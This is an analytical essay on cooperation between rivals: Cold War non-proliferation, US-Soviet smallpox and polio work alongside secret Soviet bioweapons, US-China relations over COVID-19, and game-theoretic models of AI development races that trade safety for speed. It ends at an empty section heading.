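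In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), four scholars review this argument and related work. One of them, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, doubts that trouble with France and China drove the change. He thinks the main cause was the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States. While America was nearly invulnerable, it could safely share weapons with allies to strengthen NATO. Once a war in Europe could destroy American cities, the United States had to control every weapon that might start one, and both superpowers needed a stable settlement in Germany. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the allies became difficult and the Soviet missile force grew during the same few years.

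Soviet policy towards India fits Nuti's emphasis on Germany rather well. In 1967 and 1968, Indian criticism of the draft treaty irritated Moscow, which feared that West Germany would adopt the same objections. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. By then, West Germany had already accepted the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China.

Francis Gavin, whose work the forum also discusses, puts more weight on a long American effort to keep both friends and enemies from getting nuclear weapons. He counts security guarantees among the tools, since allies under American protection have less need for their own weapons. On his account, the United States had its own reasons to limit proliferation, with or without Soviet help, and relied heavily on alliances to do so. This explains restraint in countries such as West Germany and South Korea better than it explains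 why Washington negotiated with Moscow.

Another explanation is norms. As more countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments came to see building a bomb as illegitimate, and some that could have built one, such as Sweden, decided against it. Norms may well explain why so many members needed no coercion, but they explain less about the superpowers' behavior, because the superpowers' objections to the bomb depended heavily on who was building it.

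### Exceptions for friends

The United States tried and failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from building nuclear weapons, then settled for asking them not to test or announce the weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that the United States still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

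These exceptions suggest that non-proliferation did not always come first, but not that collusion failed completely. The superpowers tolerated nuclear programmes in some friendly states but did not compete to give those states nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, for example, did not respond to Israel's bomb by giving one to Egypt or Syria.

The superpowers also did little for many years to keep their half of the bargain. The Soviet stockpile grew from fewer than 10,000 warheads in 1968 to around 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American stockpile had peaked at about 31,000 just before the treaty opened for signature and was still above 20,000 in the mid-1980s. India refused to join a treaty that let five countries keep their bombs and forbade everyone else to build one, and its leaders later called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid". China and France stayed out until 1992. West German conservatives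 were just as angry. Franz Josef Strauss, then finance minister, compared the treaty to a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

The complaint about disarmament persists. Members review the treaty about every five years, and the 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, calls the text it failed to adopt "very modest", since it would mainly have reaffirmed the treaty and earlier decisions. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of a passage from an earlier draft condemning American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament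 looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

The treaty remains in force. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and it does not depend on agreed conference documents. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, while India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But the cooperation behind the treaty has weakened. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns of a three-way arms race that now includes China. Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers. With three, each has one more rival that might protect a favoured state or leave the others to bear the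 burden of stopping proliferation.

American and Soviet officials cooperated against proliferation even when relations were very bad. According to NTI, they held high-level consultations on the subject every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, a period that included the invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". The meetings neither required the two sides to think well of each other nor gave them much reason to. As with the accidents agreement, a hostile Soviet leadership had as much reason to take part as a peaceful one, because either would have wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

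## What did cooperation against epidemics do to the rivalry?

Cooperation against epidemics saved millions of lives but did very little to ease the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scientists from the two countries brought a new polio vaccine into use, and their governments led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. For much of this time, the Soviet Union was secretly making weapons from smallpox and other diseases, which from 1975 violated a treaty it had helped write. The United States and China later worked together on several outbreaks, then quarreled bitterly over COVID-19.

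### An American vaccine and a Soviet trial

Polio mostly struck children and left some of them paralysed. By 1955 the United States had an injected vaccine, developed by Jonas Salk. Another American virologist, Albert Sabin, was working on an oral vaccine made from live, weakened virus, and he needed to test it on many children without immunity. These were becoming hard to find in the United States, where millions had already received Salk's vaccine. The Soviet Union had plenty of them, and its polio epidemics were getting worse.

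Sabin met the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov in 1956, on visits that both governments had approved. According to Newsday, an official 1958 agreement on scientific and cultural exchanges then gave such work a structure. Sabin did not patent his vaccine, and he told Chumakov how to make it. TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain* repeats a story that the Soviet authorities at first refused permission, and that Chumakov got around them through Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member he knew.

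In 1959 Soviet doctors gave Sabin's polio vaccine to about 10 million children. The government then offered it to everyone under 20, a group that *Vaccine Diplomacy* puts at 100 million people and other accounts put at 77 million. Some American scientists doubted the Soviet results, so the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, to review the trials. She found them sound, and the United States licensed the vaccine in the early 1960s.

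Each side had something the other lacked. The Soviet Union took the larger risk, because a weakened live polio virus can sometimes regain the ability to paralyse. But this medical risk left the country no more exposed to American attack, so Washington could learn little about Soviet foreign policy from the decision to accept it. In May 1960, during the mass vaccination, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed.

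### Smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis to eradicate smallpox. He led the first Soviet delegation to attend since the Soviet bloc walked out of the organization about ten years earlier. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Zhdanov argued that a worldwide campaign would be cheaper than vaccinating people at home forever, and promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

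Washington showed little enthusiasm for the Soviet smallpox plan. It was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria, in which the Soviet Union had no role, and the smallpox plan looked like a bid to seize the initiative. *A Pox on Your Narrative*, by the historian Manela, describes the American view as being that the Soviets could join the malaria campaign if they were so keen on cooperation. The World Health Assembly endorsed smallpox eradication in 1959, but for several years the programme had a budget of at most $200,000 and five staff.

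The rivalry helped to produce the Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox, but it also delayed the work for most of a decade. President Johnson committed the United States to eradication in May 1965. By then mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT and the malaria campaign was failing. The Vietnam War was also hurting America's reputation in poorer countries, and smallpox eradication was a cheap and uncontroversial way to repair it. The WHO began a properly funded campaign in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year.

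The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine for the smallpox eradication programme. It sent 1.4 billion directly to recipient countries and the rest through the WHO. The United States gave about 190 million doses and $25 million in direct payments. It also provided the programme's director, Donald Henderson, and was the largest contributor to the WHO's own budget. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

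Neither superpower had much reason to cheat. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a think-tank study of the campaign, reports that the United States spent $15–20 million a year controlling smallpox at home and about $32 million in total eradicating it abroad. The savings from eradication therefore repaid the whole American contribution within about two years. A government that held back its share would mainly have delayed its own savings, unlike one that cheated on an arms agreement.

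The two governments still had to agree on who ran the programme and who got the credit. Moscow objected to an American director, arguing that eradication had been a Soviet idea. Dmitry Venediktov, who headed the Soviet delegation, later told Henderson, "We have checked you out," and promised full support. When some Soviet vaccine was of poor quality, Henderson settled the matter privately and told his staff not to discuss such problems openly. He always credited the Soviet Union with starting the campaign. The one failure he recalled concerned a quotation from the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, which a Soviet co-author insisted on keeping out of the final report.

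Manela thinks the campaign succeeded partly because top leaders lost interest after approving it. Mid-level officials who respected each other's expertise could then do the work, while the WHO took credit that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. He also suspects Henderson's account makes the cooperation sound smoother than it was.

Even supporters of the campaign did not necessarily want better relations. One Johnson administration official defended American health aid by calling disease and poverty "the best breeding place for Communism". A government could therefore work with the Soviet Union on smallpox to compete with it. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) looks to this history for a way to ease tensions between the United States and Russia. The history gives limited support for that hope, since Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December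 1979, the month experts certified that smallpox was gone.

### The smallpox weapon

The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, and after the Second World War it made a weapon from the smallpox virus. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its biological weapons. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. They signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

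Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, just as it was agreeing to the Biological Weapons Convention. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make diseases harder to treat or detect. It grew to 40–50 research and production sites, with spare factories that could produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. The convention did nothing to stop this. Britain's original draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the superpowers removed them.

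In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a Soviet port on the Aral Sea, where it infected ten people and killed three. CNS, a non-proliferation research centre in California, obtained the secret Soviet report on the outbreak in 2002. CNS's analysis suggests that a weapons test on a nearby island released the virus, which then reached a passing research ship. The Soviet Union was at the time the main supplier of vaccine to the smallpox eradication campaign, which depended on finding and reporting every case, but the Soviet government kept this outbreak secret for the rest of its existence.

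An American official who judged the Soviet Union's intentions by its vaccine donations would have badly misjudged them. Imported smallpox cost the Soviet Union money whether its foreign policy was peaceful or aggressive, so its help revealed as little about its motives as joining a scheme to prevent accidental war. Eradication even made smallpox more dangerous as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating and each year more people had no immunity. Nothing suggests that the Soviet Union donated vaccine for this reason, but the donations were compatible with the worst interpretation of its aims.

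The donations were also poor evidence because the people who cooperated were mostly not the people who planned for war. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a programme more secret than the nuclear one, that very few civilian officials knew about. Venediktov may have been sincere. But Henderson could not safely have assumed that health officials had nothing to do with weapons, because Leitenberg lists the Ministry of Health among the ministries that ran major facilities for the programme.

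The evidence is mixed on whether the Soviet programme reflected aggression, as the deterrence model would suggest. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its work. American agencies had encouraged this idea until mid-1971 by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden American programme, though Leitenberg concludes from interviews that the reports did not influence the Soviet decision.

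Zilinskas thinks that senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended. He gives a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for modern biology and found that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. So fear, ambition and a scientist's search for funding all played a part. Joint work on smallpox would not have helped the United States tell these motives apart.

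Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons should have reassured the Soviet Union far more than a gift of vaccine. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted its laboratories in front of American and foreign journalists, which was a costly signal by most standards. The Soviet Union responded by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. But the signal was weaker than it looked, because the United States still had nuclear weapons and could have hidden new biological work in universities or companies.

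Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in late 1989, when the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher. In the same years he was giving up eastern Europe, the standard example of successful reassurance, so a government can evidently be sincere about one issue while lying about another.

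Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. After smallpox was eradicated, the two main research centres, in Moscow and Atlanta, still held stocks of the virus. In *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, Sandakhchiev recalls strong pressure to destroy these stocks to build confidence between the superpowers. He opposed destroying them, and both countries still have them in 2026.

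### The United States and China before 2020

The United States began cooperating with China in earnest on epidemics after Chinese officials covered up the spread of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which appeared in southern China in late 2002. The concealed cases included some in Beijing's military hospitals. In April 2003 the Chinese government changed course and dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. SARS killed about 800 people worldwide but nobody in the United States, so Washington had little reason to keep arguing about blame.

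The United States and China set up a joint programme on new infectious diseases in 2005. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expanded its Beijing office and helped train Chinese outbreak investigators. When Ebola spread through west Africa in 2014, the United States concentrated on Liberia and China on Sierra Leone, although China also built a treatment centre in Liberia. Afterwards both supported the African Union's new disease control agency, which opened in 2017. Ebola was a favourable case for cooperation because it had started in neither country and both could look generous by fighting it.

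These contacts declined as relations worsened. The US CDC had about 47 people in China at the start of 2017 and about 14 at the start of 2020. In July 2019, the American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency left because Washington was ending her post. A few more Americans in Beijing might have heard about the Wuhan outbreak sooner, but they could hardly have made the Chinese government publish what it knew.

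### COVID-19

Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by the first days of January 2020. A scientist in Shanghai released the first public genome on 11 January without permission, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day. The United States offered that month to send CDC experts, but China admitted no large international team until mid-February, when it let in a WHO mission that included two Americans.

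This secrecy came before the quarrel with Washington. Local officials feared punishment from their superiors. In January, President Trump was still praising China's "transparency". By March, with the virus spreading through American cities, he was calling it the "Chinese virus", while a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that the US Army had brought it to Wuhan. After that, each government had a reason to treat any question about the outbreak as an accusation.

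The WHO had been useful in the smallpox campaign because both Cold War superpowers could work through it, but it later became part of the dispute between the United States and China. According to CSIS, WHO staff tried to get more information from China while staying on good terms with Beijing, and critics thought they were too conciliatory. The Trump administration called the organization "China-centric" and stopped US funding for it in April 2020.

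Cooperation against COVID-19 failed even though the disease threatened the United States and China far more than smallpox had threatened the superpowers. It failed partly because each government expected to gain from the other's troubles, whereas nobody had benefited from smallpox in Bangladesh. In January 2020, when the new virus was still mostly in China, the American commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said that it would help to bring jobs back to North America. A few months later, China had the virus largely under control and was sending masks to other countries while the American response looked chaotic.

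Progress was also easier to see in the smallpox campaign than in the response to COVID-19. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed an unmistakable rash, so inspectors could check a country's claim to be free of it. People could spread COVID-19 without symptoms, and each side had grounds to doubt the other's figures. Technical experts were also never left to handle COVID-19 alone. By March 2020 the pandemic was the main business of both presidents, and a quiet arrangement like the one Henderson made over bad vaccine would have been very hard to keep secret.

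The question of fault probably did the most damage. A government that may have caused an outbreak, or let it spread, has reason to hide information that others need to stop it. The Soviet Union also hid information when its own conduct was in question. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 70 people, according to History of Vaccines. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The United States made its suspicions public in March 1980, two months before the WHO celebrated the end of smallpox. The same two governments could work together against smallpox in India or Brazil, which was nobody's fault.

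SARS shows that rivals can still cooperate after one of them mishandles an outbreak. China had plainly done so, but it punished officials, the epidemic ended within months, and few Americans were affected. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and its origin remains in dispute. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that it could not rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China had not provided the information the group had requested. Because there are so few cases and several of these conditions changed together, we cannot tell how much each one mattered.

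### The WHO without the United States

In 2021 President Biden reversed a first American withdrawal from the WHO. Trump ordered a second on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In the order he cited the organization's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China", and complained that China paid far less than the United States. In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years. In a 2020 interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation, Manela had pointed out that declining American interest was one reason China had been able to gain influence at the WHO.

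The WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without American participation. In the committee vote, 124 countries, including China, voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The agreement commits its parties to improve disease surveillance and share vaccines more fairly. It gives the WHO no power to send inspectors into a country that refuses them, so it would not have let the WHO inspect Wuhan's laboratories in 2020 without China's consent. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products companies make from them. The 2025 timetable set a deadline of May 2026 for the annex.

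The United States no longer belongs to the World Health Organization, which gave Henderson and Venediktov a neutral place to work. American and Chinese health officials can still deal with each other directly, but then any request for outbreak data comes from the rival itself.

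## Does a worse shared disaster slow a technology race?

In most formal models, a worse disaster does slow a technology race, but it may have to be far worse than losing before either side will stop. A government that fears a disaster may still cut its precautions because doing so lets it move faster, whereas neither superpower could get ahead by being careless about smallpox. In the earlier worked example, each side could choose only racing or restraint, each with a fixed chance of disaster. In other models, each side decides how much safety to give up, but only once.

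### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams, which could equally be states, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number measuring how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, the disaster hits everyone.

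A team gets 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard overtakes if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, because a higher level would lose it the race and a lower one would add risk without improving its chance of winning. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it chooses complete safety.

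With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the teams are exactly level, disaster is certain, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left.

### Making the disaster worse

Armstrong and colleagues always score a disaster as 0, but their model can represent a worse disaster as lower enmity, because enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a disaster −*C*. Converting these values to the model's scale gives enmity *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*).

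If a leader has a lead of 0.1 and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster when disaster is no worse than defeat (*C* = 0). It accepts 80 per cent at *C* = 1 and 50 per cent at *C* = 4, and at *C* = 9 it takes every precaution. A worse disaster makes the leader more careful only in proportion to its lead, so two exactly matched teams still take no precautions, however terrible the disaster is.

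That last result assumes that the state with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck, so a higher score only improves a state's odds. The race's decisiveness, *m*, determines by how much. At *m* = 10, for example, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 per cent of the time. With luck included, a worse disaster slows the race even between two equally capable states that know they are equal. Their safety level is 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With *m* = 10 and a winner who takes everything, safety rises from 0.2 at *C* = 0 to 0.4 at *C* = 1, and reaches the maximum at *C* = 4.

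### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks if they know more about their position in the race. The percentages below are the chances of disaster their formulas give for two teams with random capabilities. When capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, capability matters more and skipping precautions matters less.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
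|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. But it can win only if the other team is also weak, which becomes less likely as the range of capabilities widens. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, which can happen between strong teams as well as weak ones. Openness can still be safer, as the third row shows, if enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot.

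Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer more often than this suggests. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut corners when they learn they are close. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races between bitter rivals. The model of Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case of a decisive race, because the state with the better score always wins. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners even if its rival is equally capable, so Emery-Xu and colleagues find it more dangerous for each state to know only its own capability than for all capabilities to be public. A race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each knows only its own.

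Their historical examples include the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite *Sputnik* in 1957, by contrast, showed Washington that the Soviet Union was further along than it had thought, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project that he had let fall behind. Both cases show that information can change how fast a state builds, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it drops precautions.

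If rivals agree to slow down, inspectors who check that a side has done so may also learn how advanced its technology is. If the two sides turn out to be nearly level, knowing this could make a later breakdown of the agreement more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where carelessness by the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous, because each state bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk.

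In the evolutionary models of Han and co-authors, developers copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating carefully. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race that lasts few rounds if the technology is close and many if it is distant. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and advance at normal speed, while unsafe ones skip them and advance faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) summarises this series of models as finding that, without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. In the 2019 model, however, the risk of disaster falls only on the unsafe developer, so a worse disaster directly penalises carelessness. A shared disaster is a weaker deterrent, because a careful developer also suffers if a careless one wins.

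### Once the rival is racing

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country can develop it at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both have an expected loss of *c* from the added danger.

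Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is below 2 and an assurance game when *c* is above 2. The danger only has to outweigh this gain from better odds, not the whole advantage of being first, which here is 8.

But a country won't hold back alone, whatever the value of *c*. The second racer adds no danger, as in one case of the earlier worked example, so joining the race is worth 2 even at *c* = 100. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, which could assure each country that the other is holding back.

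They also consider what countries earn from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose each country chooses a pace and keeps to it, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. If a country that accelerates alone earns 0.5 more per round until AGI arrives, *c* has to exceed 6.5 instead of 2 before holding back together is stable. Ordinary profits can therefore keep a race going even when AGI itself is no longer worth the risk.

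Companies may reason the same way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris (2026) account of the research that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well try to win.

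Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to put into precautions. Restricting access to computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI less safe. Merging companies within one country might do little about a race between countries, since each government would keep its own resources and its own reasons to hurry.

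### When would a state pause alone?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents a model in which a state can fear disaster enough to stop racing on its own. The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if it doesn't matter who wins, to 1, if the winner takes all. *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses until the technology is completely safe.

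Four outcomes are possible:

- Both states race. Each fears the rival's victory too much to pause, even if the other does.
- Both states pause, because disaster would be so bad that neither gains by racing.
- The outcome depends on trust, as in the assurance game.
- Only the laggard races. The front-runner is likely to win anyway and pauses, while the laggard takes the risk in the hope of catching up.

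The model's formulas give the following ranges for *C* if the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both sides choose the same policy, the front-runner then wins 73 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.1 and 88 per cent of the time with a lead of 0.2.

| Front-runner's lead | Both race | Outcome depends on trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
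| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A state that pauses alone against an equal rival cuts its chance of winning from 50 to about 18 per cent. The chance of disaster also falls, because the careful state may still win, but only from 15 to about 12 per cent. A government would accept this trade only if it thought disaster was worse than defeat by nearly nine times as much as victory was better than defeat. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it would never accept, because its restraint would not reduce the danger at all.

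The table also shows that equal rivals who trust each other can reach a mutual pause at a lower *C* than rivals with a small gap, so a close race is safer in this respect. With a small gap, the laggard is harder to persuade to pause, but beyond *C* = 4.3 the front-runner will pause whatever happens, and the laggard then follows. With a larger gap, trust no longer helps, because a laggard who knows that the front-runner has paused may race for that reason. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, likewise finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

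Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier. If σ doubles to 0.2, equal rivals both pause once *C* exceeds about 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less confident of winning.

The 15 per cent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, who gave widely varying estimates for different kinds of catastrophe. In the model, it sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the figure were 5 per cent, equal rivals would need a *C* of about 2.9 before they could pause together, but only about 5.2 before each would pause whatever the other did. Racing would be less dangerous, but it would also gain a state less speed.

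In the model, a pause is temporary, and one of the two states still wins afterwards. An indefinite ban would leave both states without superintelligence, so a state that expects large benefits from the technology might accept a pause but reject a ban.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* takes expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that *C* is rising. These signs suggest that concern has grown, but none of them measures how governments compare disaster with defeat.

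### A smaller prize

If fear of the disaster can't be made much stronger, it might still be possible to shrink the prize for winning. In the formula *e* = *W*/(1 + *C*), halving the winner's advantage has the same effect on a state's choices as doubling 1 + *C*. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", under which the firm that wins the AI race gives away part of its profits. If firms have an enmity of 0.8, the winner gives away half its profits, and the firms value the good causes that receive the money at 60 per cent of a win, the effective enmity falls to 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.2 then raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.4, even though the disaster is no worse.

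Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from that of the shared danger. The paper models three AI companies that each fix the share of their computing power they use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe would wipe out all three, but each company considers only its own losses. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6 per cent.

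If the companies still ignored each other's losses but had no prize to compete for, the chance of catastrophe would be about 12 per cent, so removing the contest eliminates most of the difference. The contest's exact share depends on which factor the calculation changes first, because ignoring others' losses also makes the prize more tempting. Gan averages the two possible orders and attributes 65 per cent of the difference to the contest.

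The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not findings. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that competing companies move at that speed. The comparison with a smaller prize is more informative. If the prize shrinks from a half to a quarter of what the companies have at stake, they cut research from 50 to about 8 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent.

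Rival states would find it harder than companies to share the prize. A company can sign away profits, but a state that gains a decisive military lead can't easily hand half of it to its rival, and could later go back on whatever it had promised. States can share some of the medical and economic benefits, but this would reduce *W* only to the extent that the loser fears missing out on those benefits rather than on security.

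All of this assumes that each government chooses only once, which is a severe simplification. A government that could see its rival slow down might slow down in reply. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and other models with moves over time allow for this.

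## Can fear of disaster stop a race already under way?

Fear of a disaster can stop a race already under way if a state that slows down expects its rival to do the same, and if the pause makes the technology safer. If the rival is going to deploy the technology anyway, the size of the disaster may not matter. Two models from 2026 support these opposite conclusions, and they differ mainly in what a player expects to happen if it waits.

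### A danger that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are close to building AGI. Whoever deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI works safely and is worth *V*, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

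- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

A player prefers to lead if the first payoff is larger than the second. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out. The player therefore deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 0.8, *I* is 8, *D* is 100 and *V* is 20. The leader's expected payoff is −12 and the follower's is −20. Each player would get 0 if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow, so one of them deploys at an expected loss. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens it by raising the value the AGI must have to justify the risk, without changing the value at which the players start to deploy.

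| Cost of disaster to each player (*D*) | Value at which a player deploys | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which deployment pays for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0 and the disaster term stays in the comparison. With the numbers above and *D* at 100, the state would attack only if winning were worth more than 35. The prospect of disaster can therefore deter a state from attacking when holding back would normally avoid the disaster, but not from deploying a technology that it expects its rival to deploy anyway.

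The terms cancel exactly only if both players' systems are equally safe. A player that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it gives its own AGI a 0.8 chance of working safely and its rival's 0.75, it deploys at a value of 3.75 instead of 10, and the worse the possible disaster, the more it hurries. By the same formula, a player that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival go first, but few governments are likely to think this of their main rival.

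### Penalties, shared prizes and small disasters

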